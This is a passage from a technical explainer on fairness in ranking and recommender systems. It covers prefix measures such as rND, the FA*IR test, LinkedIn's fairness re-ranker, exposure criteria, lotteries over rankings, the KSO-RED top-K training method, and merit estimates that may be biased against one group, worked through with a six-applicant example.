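$$\text{rND}=\frac{1}{Z}\left(\frac{d_{10}}{\log_2 10}+\frac{d_{20}}{\log_2 20}+\dots+\frac{d_N}{\log_2 N}\right).$$

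The logarithm gives a gap in the top ten more weight than a gap in the top hundred. $Z$ is the highest value the sum could reach, so scores run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A second measure, rKL, replaces the absolute difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. rKL also works with more than two groups. A third, rRD, compares the ratio of protected to other people. If the top ten contains only protected people, the ratio's denominator is zero, and the measure sets the ratio to 0, the same value it has when the top ten contains no protected people. Yang and Stoyanovich recommend rRD only when the protected group is a minority.

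The measures can disagree sharply. When Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants by number of prior arrests, with black defendants as the protected group, the unfairness was 0.23 on rND and 0.04 on rKL. The rKL score is probably lower because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small gap, so moderate gaps produce very small values.

Checking every ten places also misses the order within each ten. Suppose a list has ten men and ten women, with men in places 1 to 5 and women in places 6 to 10. The top ten is half women, so rND is zero, but the five women in it get 46% less exposure on average than the five men.

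A list of six is too short to reach the first cut-off. With cut-offs every two places, the men-first and women-first lists both score 1. Schumacher and colleagues describe this as a general defect, since none of the three measures shows whether the protected group has too many places or too few.

### A statistical test on every prefix

FA\*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), the re-ranking method that DELTR was compared with, tests only whether a list has too few people from the protected group. It models a fair process as filling each place by a coin toss that picks someone from the protected group with probability $p$. For each prefix of the list, it computes the probability that this process would produce as few protected people as the prefix has, or fewer. The list fails if that probability is at or below a significance level $\alpha$ for any prefix.

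If women are the protected group, with $p=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the test compares a list with one where a fair coin decides whether each place goes to a woman. The coin would produce no women in the first three places 12.5% of the time, which is above 10%, so the test allows it. It would produce none in the first four 6.25% of the time, so a list needs a woman by the fourth place. It needs a second woman by the seventh and a third by the ninth.

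In January 2017, the job site XING, used mostly in German-speaking countries, returned one woman among its first ten results for "copywriter", in seventh place. Even with a target of 0.4, the test requires at least one woman in the first five places, so this page fails.

A list of ten goes through ten tests, so a fair process has ten chances to fail one. With a target of 0.5, 12.9% of the lists it produces would fail somewhere, more than the intended 10%. Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the significance level of each test until the overall rate is right. For a list of 100 the level is 0.0207, and for a list of 1,000 it is 0.0096. The correction has an awkward side effect, because a longer list tolerates a more lopsided top. With 1,000 places and a target of half, a single woman in the top ten is enough to pass. (*A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*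 (2020) repaired the correction for very short lists with low targets.)

To build a list that passes the test, the algorithm sorts each group by score and fills the places from the top. If the test requires a protected person at the next place, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring one left. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring person left from either group.

The target can come from a law or a voluntary commitment. Spain requires women to make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts, and a US agency has set a goal that 12% of federal workers be people with disabilities. The test enforces such a target only weakly. With a target of 12% and no correction, a list doesn't need to include a disabled worker until place 19.

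### Fixed limits, and LinkedIn's re-ranker

Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, replace the statistics with a minimum and a maximum that the designer sets for each group in every prefix. They then look for the most useful list within those limits. If neither gender may hold more than two of the first four places, the best order for the six applicants is man, man, woman, woman, man, woman.

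*Ranking with Fairness Constraints* limits how many people from each group can appear near the top of the list. When each person has one label, such as gender, its algorithm finds the best list quickly. When each person can have three or more, such as gender, ethnicity and age, even deciding whether any list meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's approximate algorithm may exceed a limit by up to a factor of two. Exposure criteria are much easier to apply to overlapping groups. Each further group adds one equation to the linear programme, and that equation has to hold only on average across the lists, not in any single list.

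The best-known deployment is LinkedIn's re-ranker for the tool that recruiters use to find candidates, described in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019). The target share $p_g$ of each gender is its share of the people who match the search. For every $k$, the top $k$ results must contain at least $\lfloor p_g k\rfloor$ people of that gender and should contain at most $\lceil p_g k\rceil$.

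The algorithm fills one place at a time:

1. If some gender would fall below its minimum at this place, take the highest-scoring person left from that gender.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring person left from any gender that is still below its maximum.

For the six applicants, both shares are one half. The best man comes first, a woman must come second, the next man comes third, and a woman must come fourth. The ranking continues to alternate between men and women down the page.

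This method can get stuck with four or more groups. If the target shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, candidates from the two small groups may take the first two places on score, and both large groups then need someone in third place. Geyik and colleagues prove that another of their algorithms, which can reorder earlier choices, never gets stuck. They deployed the simpler method because it kept the highest ranking quality in simulations and always works for attributes with up to three values.

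LinkedIn tested it over three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got re-ranked results:

| Measure | Ordinary ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum in every prefix | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worst-off gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | baseline | within 1% |
| Messages that candidates accepted | baseline | within 1% |

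Skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top 100 to its target share. A skew of −0.259 means the worst-off gender had about 77% of its target, and −0.011 means about 99%. Since recruiters' activity did not measurably change, LinkedIn gave all recruiters the re-ranker.

The experiment is good evidence that re-ranking did not hurt recruiters, but much weaker evidence about candidates. The reported message counts combine both genders, so they don't show whether more women heard from recruiters. Counting the men and women in one list also misses the day-to-day instability that Behzad and colleagues found in the same product.

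LinkedIn's engineers corrected the list at the end because the business rules applied after scoring, such as removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, could make a fair list unfair. They also judged a linear programme with $N^2$ unknowns too slow for live search.

### The six applicants, four ways

The number of women that each rule requires, and that each list contains, looks like this:

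| Women among the first … places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR, target 0.5, significance 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quota of half, rounded down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Men-first list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Alternating list, man first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The men-first list passes FA\*IR, as do all 720 possible orderings, because with only three men the first four places must include a woman. Six people are too few for a useful statistical test. Passing the men-first list is defensible for a single search, because a fair coin would often produce it. But if a site put three men on top in ten different searches, a test that looks at each list separately would pass all ten, even though a fair coin would produce that result only about once in a billion tries.

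The men-first list fails the quota of half at places 2, 3 and 4. The alternating list meets the quota, and LinkedIn's algorithm builds this same list. FA\*IR would build it only if the designer raised the target to 0.7.

Measured by exposure, the lists come out differently:

| What the site shows | Women's exposure compared with men's | FA\*IR | Women's quota of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men first, always | 45% less | passes | fails |
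| Alternating, man first, always | 25% less | passes | passes |
| Men first or women first, by fair coin | equal | every list passes | half the lists fail |
| Alternating, man first 57% of the time | 4% less | every list passes | every list passes |

The site in the second row meets its quota on every page but still gives women a quarter less attention. The site in the third row gives the two groups equal attention, but half of its visitors see three men on top and the other half see three women, which breaks the quota for men.

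The last row satisfies every criterion. It is one of the optimal solutions of the linear programme for merit-proportional exposure, and its 4% gap is the one that merit justifies. In this example, every optimal solution puts one man and one woman in each pair of places, so each list meets the quota even though the programme doesn't require it. This is a coincidence that arises because each woman scores exactly 0.03 below one man. With less regular scores, the best fair lottery can include lists that break a quota.

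### Exposure as a weighted count

The two kinds of rule are closer than they look. Let $N_k$ be the number of a group's members in the first $k$ places. The group's total exposure in a list of $n$ places is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(v_k-v_{k+1})\,N_k,\qquad v_{n+1}=0.$$

For example, someone in third place counts in $N_3$, $N_4$ and every later prefix, and the differences between consecutive weights from third place on add up to $v_3$. For six places with logarithmic weights, the differences are 0.369, 0.131, 0.069, 0.044, 0.031 and 0.356.

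A prefix quota sets a separate minimum for each $N_k$, while an exposure rule constrains one weighted sum of them. With an exposure rule, a surplus at one cut-off can therefore make up for a shortfall at another, or a surplus in one list for a shortfall in the next.

This also explains the 25% gap. In the alternating list, the women are one person behind the men at places 1, 3 and 5, and level at places 2, 4 and 6. Nearly four fifths of the gap comes from first place alone, where the quota, rounded down, requires no women. On a page of ten, the gap falls to 20%.

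Changing the weights can make exposure into a head count. Suppose an employer interviews the first $K$ people and ignores the rest. The position weight is then 1 down to place $K$ and 0 below it. All the differences vanish except the one at $K$, and the exposure of person $i$ becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij},$$

the probability of reaching the top $K$. A group's total exposure is the expected number of its members there. Equal exposure now means that the same fraction of each group gets in on average, which is the top-$k$ comparison at the start of this section, taken over many lists. Singh and Joachims allow for such weights, since a designer can set any weight to zero below a cut-off. They keep the logarithmic curve above it, which is a mixture of the two. (*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* trains a model for a cut-off of this kind.)

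With three interviews, merit-proportional exposure requires an average of 1.47 women and 1.53 men in the top three. Since no single list can meet these averages, the ranking has to be chosen by lottery, with two women in the top three 47% of the time and one woman otherwise.

The choice of weights matters even when the exposure rule is met exactly. The linear programme for the six applicants had two equally good solutions. One is the alternating mix in the table, and the other is a lottery that randomises only the top two places and always puts a man third. If the employer interviews three people, the alternating mix sends 1.57 men and 1.43 women on average, while the lottery always sends two men and one woman.

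Designers should therefore ask how the list will be read before choosing a curve. Graded weights suit a reader whose attention fades down the page, and a cut-off suits a fixed number of interviews. Often nobody knows where the reader will stop, which is the best argument for quotas in every prefix. Both FA\*IR and LinkedIn's engineers rely on this argument.

### Head count or merit

Prefix quotas don't depend on how relevant each group's members are, as the survey *Fairness in Ranking* notes of both FA\*IR and the limits of Celis and colleagues. Scores only determine who fills each group's places.

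Suppose again that the men have relevance 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. A quota of half puts a woman in second place and lowers DCG by 11%. That is about half the loss from equal exposure, because a man can still come first every time. The sorted list doesn't violate the one-sided merit criterion, because it gives the men only 1.82 times the women's exposure, the most possible with six places, and their relevance would justify far more.

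LinkedIn's version brings merit back as a yes-or-no qualification. It bases the target on the people who match the search, and the machine-learned score has no effect on how many places each gender gets. Geyik and colleagues connect this to equality of opportunity, which requires that a qualified person's chance of reaching the top not depend on gender. If the target were based on all candidates, qualified or not, the rule would be demographic parity.

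Ignoring the scores can be an advantage. Zehlike and colleagues designed FA\*IR for operators who have reason to think the ranking is biased and who supply the target from outside. A merit-based rule would build that bias into the target. The weakness is that somebody has to know the right share and, for FA\*IR, which group to protect. Raj and Ekstrand point out that FA\*IR never penalises a list for having too many protected people, so the women-first list passes.

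Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* that the most useful way to fill a quota also ranks members of the same group strictly by score, so the better-scored of two near-equals always comes first, though the difference may be an error in the estimate. FA\*IR does measure a different harm to individuals, the loss from being ranked below someone with a lower score. In the alternating list, the man with relevance 0.79 is ranked below a woman with 0.77, so he loses 0.02.

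### Fair on average or fair in every list

A lottery can be a fair procedure even if each outcome is lopsided. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) uses economists' terms for this distinction, with *ex ante* fairness describing the procedure that picks the list and *ex post* fairness describing the resulting list.

Suppose a committee hiring one director asks for one list, reads it from the top and stops somewhere. An average over many lists means little to the applicants, because nobody will draw the other lists. If the coin lands on men first, the women in places 4 to 6 bear the whole loss. Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, conclude that high-stakes rankings that don't repeat need a guarantee for the particular list shown. Gorantla and colleagues add that the law may require such a guarantee in recruiting. They also note that if a fair coin fills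 each of the top ten places, the lists average five women, but 17% of them have three or fewer.

When a million people make the same search, a fixed alternating list gives the best man a million looks and the best woman 631,000, though their relevance differs by only 0.03. That list still satisfies every quota in the table above. The lottery avoids this gap, and chance hardly matters over so many draws. After 10,000 searches, a fair coin's split falls between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. Exposure is the better measure here because the unfairness comes from repeating the same small advantage.

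The main objection to averages is that they can hide unfairness. Rastogi and Joachims cite de Jonge and Hiemstra's *UNFair* (2023), a paper on search-engine manipulation that averaged measures can't detect. Suppose a job site can guess which half of its visitors are about to hire and which half are only browsing. It shows a list with men first to those about to hire and a list with women first to those browsing. Men and women get the same average exposure, but only the men get jobs.

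This site isn't running a lottery, because the list it shows depends on who is looking. In a real lottery, serious employers and browsers are equally likely to see each list, so average exposure is the same for both. An auditor can test this by checking exposure separately for visitors who went on to hire. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, which still qualifies as long as the site scrambles the identity before using it to choose a list. Requiring a real lottery answers the charge of manipulation, but it doesn't help the committee, which has only one list.

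The two guarantees can also be combined. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* draws only from lists that meet the group limits, and chooses the probabilities to make the worst-off individual as well off as possible. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) keeps the order within each group and randomises over lists that meet the limits. If the top three must include at least one man and one woman, 18 of the 20 possible gender patterns for the six applicants qualify. Choosing among these 18 with equal probability gives both groups the same expected exposure, and every list drawn meets the top-three requirement.

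The method of Gorantla and colleagues handles larger problems. Splitting a matrix of position probabilities into lists, as the linear programme does, can produce lists that break the group limits, even if the matrix meets them on average. They get round this by dividing the list into blocks, such as pages:

1. Solve a linear programme that includes the group limits for each block and a minimum chance for each person to appear in each block.
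2. Reduce the solution to the probability that each person lands in each block.
3. Split those probabilities into a lottery over assignments of people to blocks, each of which meets the limits exactly.
4. Draw one assignment and sort the people within each block by relevance.

The method guarantees at least a fixed share of the best possible utility, which for DCG is 81% with blocks of two and 64% with blocks of four. In tests on synthetic and real data, every list met the limits, and utility was at most 6% below that of the baselines.

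Step 4 can still leave exposure unequal. With the six applicants and blocks of two, every block would hold one man and one woman, and the man would come first because he always has the higher relevance. The women would therefore still get 25% less exposure. A site could fix this by also randomising the order within each block. This wouldn't change the block's group counts, so every list would still meet its limits.

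## Can a ranker be trained to be fair at the top?

Re-rankers like LinkedIn's correct a list after a model has scored the candidates, so they need every candidate's group label at every search. A model trained to produce a balanced top could remove the need for those labels at search time. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* proposes an algorithm, KSO-RED, that trains a ranker to give two groups equal exposure within the first $K$ places. The paper's intended uses include job interviews and disaster relief, where decision-makers act only on the top of the list.

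### The top-K exposure disparity

KSO-RED scores each item and sorts by score, without drawing random lists. It also computes exposure from the scores, not from the positions. An item with score $h_i$ gets

$$e_i=\frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}},$$

which is its probability of coming first in a Plackett-Luce model. DELTR uses the same idea. The top-K exposure disparity adds up the exposure of each group's members in the top $K$ and divides by the size of the whole group:

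$$D_K=\frac{1}{|G_0|}\sum_{i\in G_0,\ \text{top }K}e_i-\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{i\in G_1,\ \text{top }K}e_i .$$

Training minimises a smooth surrogate for NDCG loss plus $C$ times the average of $\tfrac12 D_K^2$ over the queries. The weight $C$ has the same role as $\lambda$.

Suppose the six job applicants' relevance values are used as their scores. Exposure then ranges from 0.171 for the top-ranked man to 0.163 for the lowest-ranked woman, and the groups differ by only 0.005 over the full list. With $K=3$, no woman reaches the top three, so the women's exposure drops to zero and the gap rises to 0.169. The full-list measure does not show this exclusion.

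The cut-off matters much less when scores are far apart. If the six scores were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first three people would hold 95% of the softmax exposure, compared with 64% under logarithmic position weights. The gap would be 0.302 over the full list and 0.318 in the top three. With scores this far apart, a full-list penalty built on softmax exposure already gives most weight to the top.

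### Finding the cut-off without sorting

Membership of the top $K$ changes in jumps, so it has no usable gradient, and sorting thousands of films for every user at every training step would be slow. KSO-RED instead looks for the score threshold $t$ that separates the top $K$ from the rest, by minimising

$$\frac{K+\varepsilon}{N}\,t+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\,h_i-t),\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1 .$$

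The slope of this function is $K+\varepsilon$ minus the number of items scoring above $t$, all divided by $N$. Suppose the scores are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, with $K=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Just below 3, three items score above $t$ and the slope is −0.1. Just above 3, two do and the slope is +0.1. The minimum is therefore at 3, the third-highest score, and the top two items score above it. In general, the threshold is the $(K+1)$-th highest score.

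The function still has corners, so the researchers smooth them and add a small term, $\tfrac{\tau}{2}t^2$, which gives the problem a single minimum. That term moves the cut-off by about $N\tau t$ places, so $\tau$ has to be small. With 305 items, a threshold of 1 and $\tau=0.01$, it would let in about three extra items. Finally, they replace the yes-or-no membership test with a sigmoid of $h_i-t$, which is near 1 for scores well above the threshold and near 0 for scores well below it.

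Training now has two levels. The outer level adjusts the model's parameters, and the inner level finds each user's threshold for those parameters.

### Running averages, and what the theorem covers

The disparity is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both averages over a user's items. A small random batch of items gives a noisy estimate of each average, and dividing by a noisy number biases the result, which is the problem that kept merit out of FULTR's denominator. KSO-RED reduces the noise by storing a running estimate of each average and blending in the new batch:

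$$u_{\text{new}}=\gamma\,u_{\text{batch}}+(1-\gamma)\,u_{\text{old}} .$$

With $\gamma=0.2$, a stored value of 1.5 and a batch value of 2.5 give a new running estimate of 1.7. If the model did not change, the running estimate would be about a third as noisy as a single batch. The algorithm similarly moves the threshold in small steps. In the reported tests, $\gamma=0.2$ gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than 0.6 or 1.0, where 1.0 means using only the current batch.

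They also state a convergence result taken from K-SONG, an earlier algorithm for NDCG in the top $K$. If the scores are bounded and smooth and the batch noise is limited, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ steps to reach parameters where the gradient's typical size is at most $\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ takes about 16 times as many steps.

The researchers describe this as a guarantee of satisfying fairness constraints in the top $K$, which overstates the result. A small gradient means that training has settled, but it can settle at a large disparity if $C$ is small.

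The program they ran also differs from the one in the theorem, because it ignores the gradient of the sigmoid. Write $\psi_j$ for item $j$'s sigmoid value, and $c_j$ for $1/|G_0|$ or $-1/|G_1|$ depending on its group. The penalty's derivative with respect to the item's score is then

$$D_K\,e_j\,(c_j\psi_j-D_K).$$

For an item far below the cut-off, $\psi_j$ is close to zero, leaving $-e_jD_K^2$, which doesn't depend on the group. An excluded woman and an excluded man with the same score therefore get the same push upwards. The women get in mostly because the penalty pushes down the men in the top $K$. That may be good enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

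### The tests on film ratings

The researchers tested KSO-RED on 20 million film ratings from MovieLens and a random 20 million from Netflix. Their groups were horror films against all others, documentaries against all others, and films from before 1990 against newer ones. For each test user, the model ranked 305 films, of which the user had rated five. SO-RED is the same method with the full-list penalty, and NG-DE joins K-SONG's NDCG loss to DELTR's penalty. The researchers print these values of NDCG and the exposure gap, with $C$ at 100,000 for the four methods that have a fairness term:

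| Method | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term (K-SONG) | 0.577, gap 0.0139 | 0.591, gap 0.0069 | 0.597, gap 0.0034 |
| KSO-RED | 0.572, gap 0.0095 | 0.585, gap 0.0042 | 0.590, gap 0.0012 |
| SO-RED | 0.574, gap 0.0103 | 0.589, gap 0.0063 | 0.595, gap 0.0012 |
| NG-DE | 0.571, gap 0.0135 | 0.586, gap 0.0048 | 0.591, gap 0.0011 |
| DELTR | 0.545, gap 0.0114 | 0.566, gap 0.0042 | 0.559, gap 0.0008 |

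(The huge value of $C$ comes from the squaring. A gap of 0.01 adds only 0.00005 to the loss before $C$ multiplies it.)

The researchers also plotted whole trade-off curves by varying $C$. They report that KSO-RED had higher NDCG than the outside baselines at the same gap on all three data sets. The table gives weaker evidence for the top-K idea itself. At $K=50$, KSO-RED cuts the gap by 32% and SO-RED by 26%, but SO-RED keeps slightly more NDCG. KSO-RED has a clear advantage in fairness at $K=100$, where it cuts the gap by 39% and SO-RED by 9%. At $K=200$, the two gaps are equal and SO-RED has the better NDCG, which is unsurprising because 200 films are two thirds of the list. NDCG differs by at most 0.007 across the first four rows, while its standard deviations are around 0.05.

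Fairness also seems to reduce ranking quality only slightly here, for a reason that wouldn't apply to hiring. If the 300 unrated films, which make up most of the list, all count as irrelevant, the ranker can reorder them without changing NDCG. KSO-RED took 127 minutes to train, compared with 126 for SO-RED, 84 for DELTR and 1,522 for the adversarial method of Memarrast and colleagues.

### What a smaller gap means

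KSO-RED aims for equal exposure without accounting for merit, so a user who loves horror films and one who never watches them get the same exposure target. Grouping films by genre and release date is convenient for testing but reveals little about groups that suffer discrimination. The method also handles only two groups at a time and has ten settings to tune.

The researchers score all the methods on the disparity that KSO-RED minimises. As with DELTR's penalty, a ranker can shrink this disparity without changing any film's position, by dividing all its scores by a large constant. Every film's exposure is then close to 1/305 and the gap can't exceed 0.0033, well below the 0.0139 of the ranker without a fairness term at $K=50$. The NDCG loss discourages this flattening because it rewards a margin between scores, and the researchers show pictures of the most unfair 0.02% of rankings becoming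 more mixed. But a measure based on positions would have shown whether the films moved.

*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* does not compare KSO-RED with Fair-PG-Rank, its closest relative. The paper classifies Singh and Joachims's 2019 work, which introduced Fair-PG-Rank, as post-processing, on the grounds that such methods depend on a separate model of relevance. That is true of their 2018 linear programme, but Fair-PG-Rank trains the scoring model itself. The misclassification may explain the omission, since the paper compares KSO-RED only with methods that act during training.

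They also had to sweep $C$ from zero to values as high as a billion. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, avoid the sweep by setting a limit on the groups' softmax exposure gap and adjusting the penalty weight during training. They store a weight $u$ and compute a working weight $\max(0,\,u+\rho c)$, where $c$ is the amount by which the current batch exceeds the limit. The model trains with the working weight, while $u$ moves only part of the way towards it, so one noisy batch can't move $u$ far. With $u=2$, $\rho=10$ and $c=0.05$, the working weight is 2.5 and $u$ might move to 2.1. If the next batch is well within the limit, with $c=-0.3$, the working weight is zero and $u$ falls to 1.68. Their constraint covers the whole list, but the same mechanism could in principle replace the sweep in KSO-RED.

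A penalty on a gap also doesn't determine who is made worse off to close it. *Yielding Fairness* (Tavory, Bar and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that block risky payments up to a revenue budget. It counts an objection whenever the system blocks a payment that another accepted rule would have let through at the same budget. On ten families of public data, each correction fitted to a group objective raised some group's level of objections on new data. Cutting the block rate of all contested payments by one common factor, regardless of group, raised nobody's level and removed about half of the objections. It still prevented 94.6% of the fraud and other losses that the original system prevented. Payment blocking is far from film ranking, but a test of KSO-RED could borrow the check by reporting each group's exposure separately.

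### What one score per item cannot do

Sorting by score creates a further difficulty at the top of the list. Singh and colleagues prove that no scoring function reaches every trade-off, using a simple case where all the men are equally relevant, all the women are equally relevant, and the model sees only relevance and group. Any scoring function then puts the same group first in every list. But the best order depends on who else is in the list, so a page with nine men and one woman needs a different order from a page with one man and nine women.

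They exclude fairness measures defined directly on the scores, such as KSO-RED's softmax disparity. KSO-RED might therefore do well on its own measure and still produce a sorted list that favors one group.

Even when suitable scores exist, finding them can be difficult. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-$k$ Selection* (2025) studies how to choose weights for a weighted sum of features so that the top $k$ contains the right number of people from each group. When there are two groups of equal size and each must get exactly half the places, this is at least as hard as finding weights that put one particular candidate in the top $k$.

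### Quotas in every list, by policy gradient

Gorantla and colleagues get round the problem by taking the balance between groups out of the scores altogether. Their group-fair Plackett-Luce model, from 2023, takes a minimum and a maximum number of places for each group in the top $k$ and draws a list in three steps:

1. Pick how many places each group gets, with equal probability for every combination within the limits.
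2. Shuffle those places, which decides the group that fills each position.
3. Fill each group's places with a Plackett-Luce draw among its own members.

Every list meets the limits, both in training and in use. Training an ordinary Plackett-Luce model and discarding the lists that break a limit would be impractical with many groups, because in bad cases the number of draws needed for one acceptable list grows roughly as $k^\ell$ for $k$ places and $\ell$ groups. With ten places and five groups, that is about 100,000 draws.

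Because the first two steps don't use the scores, the gradient splits into one part per group, and PL-Rank-3 estimates each part. If the top three of the six applicants must include at least one man and one woman, each of the top three places goes to a woman half the time.

The model never compares a man with a woman. If it orders each group perfectly, the lottery loses 1.0% of DCG in the top three compared with the best list allowed, which is man, man, woman. If the women's relevance is 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it loses 33%. Ignoring comparisons between groups makes sense if the scores underrate the women, but it loses a lot of ranking quality if the difference in relevance is real.

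The 2023 experiments used film ratings, German Credit and records of home loans. The table gives average running times in seconds:

| Data | Groups | Places ranked | Group-fair model | Ordinary PL-Rank-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | five genres | 10 of up to 588 | 4,285 | 118 |
| German Credit | gender | 20 of up to 25 | 3,008 | 59 |
| Home loans, Alaska | gender | 25 of up to 25 | 1,528 | 50 |
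| Home loans, Connecticut | gender | 25 of up to 100 | 7,850 | 673 |

The group-fair model was 12 to 51 times slower and spent most of that time sampling group patterns. It matched the ordinary model's NDCG when the labels were clean, and almost always beat the ordinary model followed by re-ranking, including with LinkedIn's algorithm. In the Alaska test, a list of 25 contains every applicant, so a limit on head counts can't change anything and the effect must come from shuffling the places.

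The researchers also trained on data in which they had multiplied the relevance labels of women, the minority group, by a constant below one. Measured on the true labels, the group-fair model did nearly as well as an ordinary model trained on undistorted labels. The test suits the method because this scaling doesn't change the order among the women.

Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) turn the approach into a general framework in *Optimizing Learning-to-Rank Models for Ex-Post Fair Relevance*. Their objective, "ex-post fair relevance", is the expected relevance over only those lists that satisfy the group-fairness limits. They report better fairness and relevance than post-processing on MovieLens and on data from the lending site Kiva.

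### An outside test against decision trees

In *LambdaFair for Fair and Effective Ranking*, Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando compared the group-fair model with their own tree-based model, LambdaFair. LambdaFair extends LambdaMART, which builds decision trees by calculating how much a metric would change if two items swapped places. It also includes each swap's effect on rND, Yang and Stoyanovich's measure, which compares head counts at several cut-offs.

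The difficulty is that rND doesn't specify a single right order. Suppose a list has six pages, the last two belong to the protected group, only the fifth is relevant, and the first cut-off comes after three places. One protected page should move into the top three. Moving the fifth page up helps users as well, while moving the sixth up doesn't, and moving both overshoots. One version of LambdaFair therefore first works out the most relevant list among those with the lowest rND, and trains towards it. The table shows that version's NDCG and rND for the top 15 places, both out of 100, with lower rND being fairer:

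| Method | Web search | Home loans | German Credit, by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART | 55.0, rND 26.5 | 96.1, rND 19.2 | 100.0, rND 29.2 |
| LambdaFair | 54.4, rND 24.6 | 95.5, rND 18.9 | 99.4, rND 20.4 |
| PL-Rank-3 | 47.5, rND 24.3 | 88.4, rND 19.1 | 89.2, rND 21.0 |
| Group-fair Plackett-Luce | 48.8, rND 24.1 | 88.4, rND 19.0 | 90.8, rND 20.5 |

The group-fair model was hardly fairer than PL-Rank-3, which had no fairness objective in this test. This is probably because Marcuzzi and colleagues assumed that group membership is unknown at prediction time. Without it, the group-fair model can't assign positions in the ranking to groups, so its fairness guarantee no longer holds.

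The perfect score on German Credit also looks too good. The test builds 100,000 lists of 50 from the same 1,000 people, so the trees' training data probably included most of the test applicants. The web-search result is better evidence, and the trees lead by about six points there. Training the trees took 18 minutes on ordinary processors, while training the group-fair model took 1,272 minutes on a graphics card.

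### Merit and the top K together

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare merit-proportional policy gradient directly with top-K training. Singh and colleagues compare Plackett-Luce training with re-ranking, but they measure disparity in relevance-weighted exposure over the whole list. Chinta and colleagues compare a policy-gradient agent with quota-style control, but their target is a fixed share for each category. They name FairCo as the most significant baseline they left out. On synthetic data, their agent did worse than a network trained by random search, but it did better on real logs.

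Fair-PG-Rank can handle both goals because it accepts any position weights, including a cut-off at $K$, which makes a group's exposure the fraction of its members in the top $K$. With three interviews, the difference in ratios is 1/0.79 = 1.27 for the men-first list and −1/0.76 = −1.32 for the women-first list. Training would push the policy towards a mix of lists in which these differences cancel. The method never differentiates the metric, so the sharp cut-off needs no threshold search or sigmoid.

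Oosterhuis and colleagues also define exposure as a sum over the first $K$ places, and their losses on the ratio of exposure to relevance would work with the same weights. However, the error in their published gradient would be much more harmful here than with logarithmic weights. When every place down to $K$ has a weight of 1, the error multiplies each item's exposure gradient by one minus the item's chance of ranking in the first $K$. For a candidate with a 90% chance of an interview, the gradient would be a tenth of its correct size, so anyone training for a fixed number of interviews needs the corrected estimator.

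## What if merit is estimated badly for one group?

Merit-proportional exposure allocates attention in proportion to estimated merit, so errors in one group's estimates distort that group's share. The labels may reflect other people's prejudice, or the estimates may be right on average but much less precise for one group. Estimates that are accurate on average for each group can also be wrong for particular kinds of job or product.

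### Labels that record prejudice

As in the earlier example of biased employers, a merit-based rule gives a group less exposure when the labels are prejudiced against it. The disparity measure can't detect this because it uses the same labels. Collecting more labels from the same raters would not help. Correcting clicks for position would not help either, because it estimates how often users would click on an item they saw, and their prejudice still affects those clicks.

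Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, point out that search researchers developed relevance to serve the searcher, and fairness researchers then adopted it as a measure of what an item deserves. The paper proposes five criteria for such a measure. Better items should get higher estimates (credibility), estimates should settle as data accumulates (consistency), and they should barely change between training runs (stability). Ratios between estimates should match ratios between true merits (comparability), and every item should have an unbiased estimate (availability).

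Proportional exposure depends especially on merit estimates being comparable. If two applicants have merits of 0.8 and 0.4 and the model estimates 0.8 and 0.6, their order is right, but the better applicant gets a third more exposure instead of twice as much.

One study tested relevance estimates inferred from simulated clicks on two synthetic data sets and one of Wikipedia articles. On all three, the estimates met three of five criteria and failed two. Their rank correlation with the true labels was between 0.09 and 0.27, below the chosen threshold of 0.3. They also failed the availability criterion, but this means little because continuous predictions can hardly have the same distribution as labels with a few grades. The ratio between the groups' averages was accurate (1.02 against a true 1.04 on Wikipedia), but this was easy on the synthetic data, where the groups were equally relevant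 by design. The tests took the labels as true merit, so they don't cover prejudiced labels.

In their 2021 work on uncertain merit, Singh and colleagues describe an admissions officer who believes that tutoring inflates wealthy applicants' test scores. They recommend that the officer state how likely each level of merit is, given the score and the family's wealth, and rank applicants using those probabilities rather than subtract points from the scores. Other people can then dispute or audit the assumption, though someone still has to know roughly how large the bias is.

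### The college that never reads 2,000 applications

On one of Balagopalan and colleagues' synthetic data sets, the estimates correlated more strongly with true relevance for men (0.26) than for women (0.20), although the group averages matched. Rastogi and Joachims give an example in which such a difference excludes a whole group.

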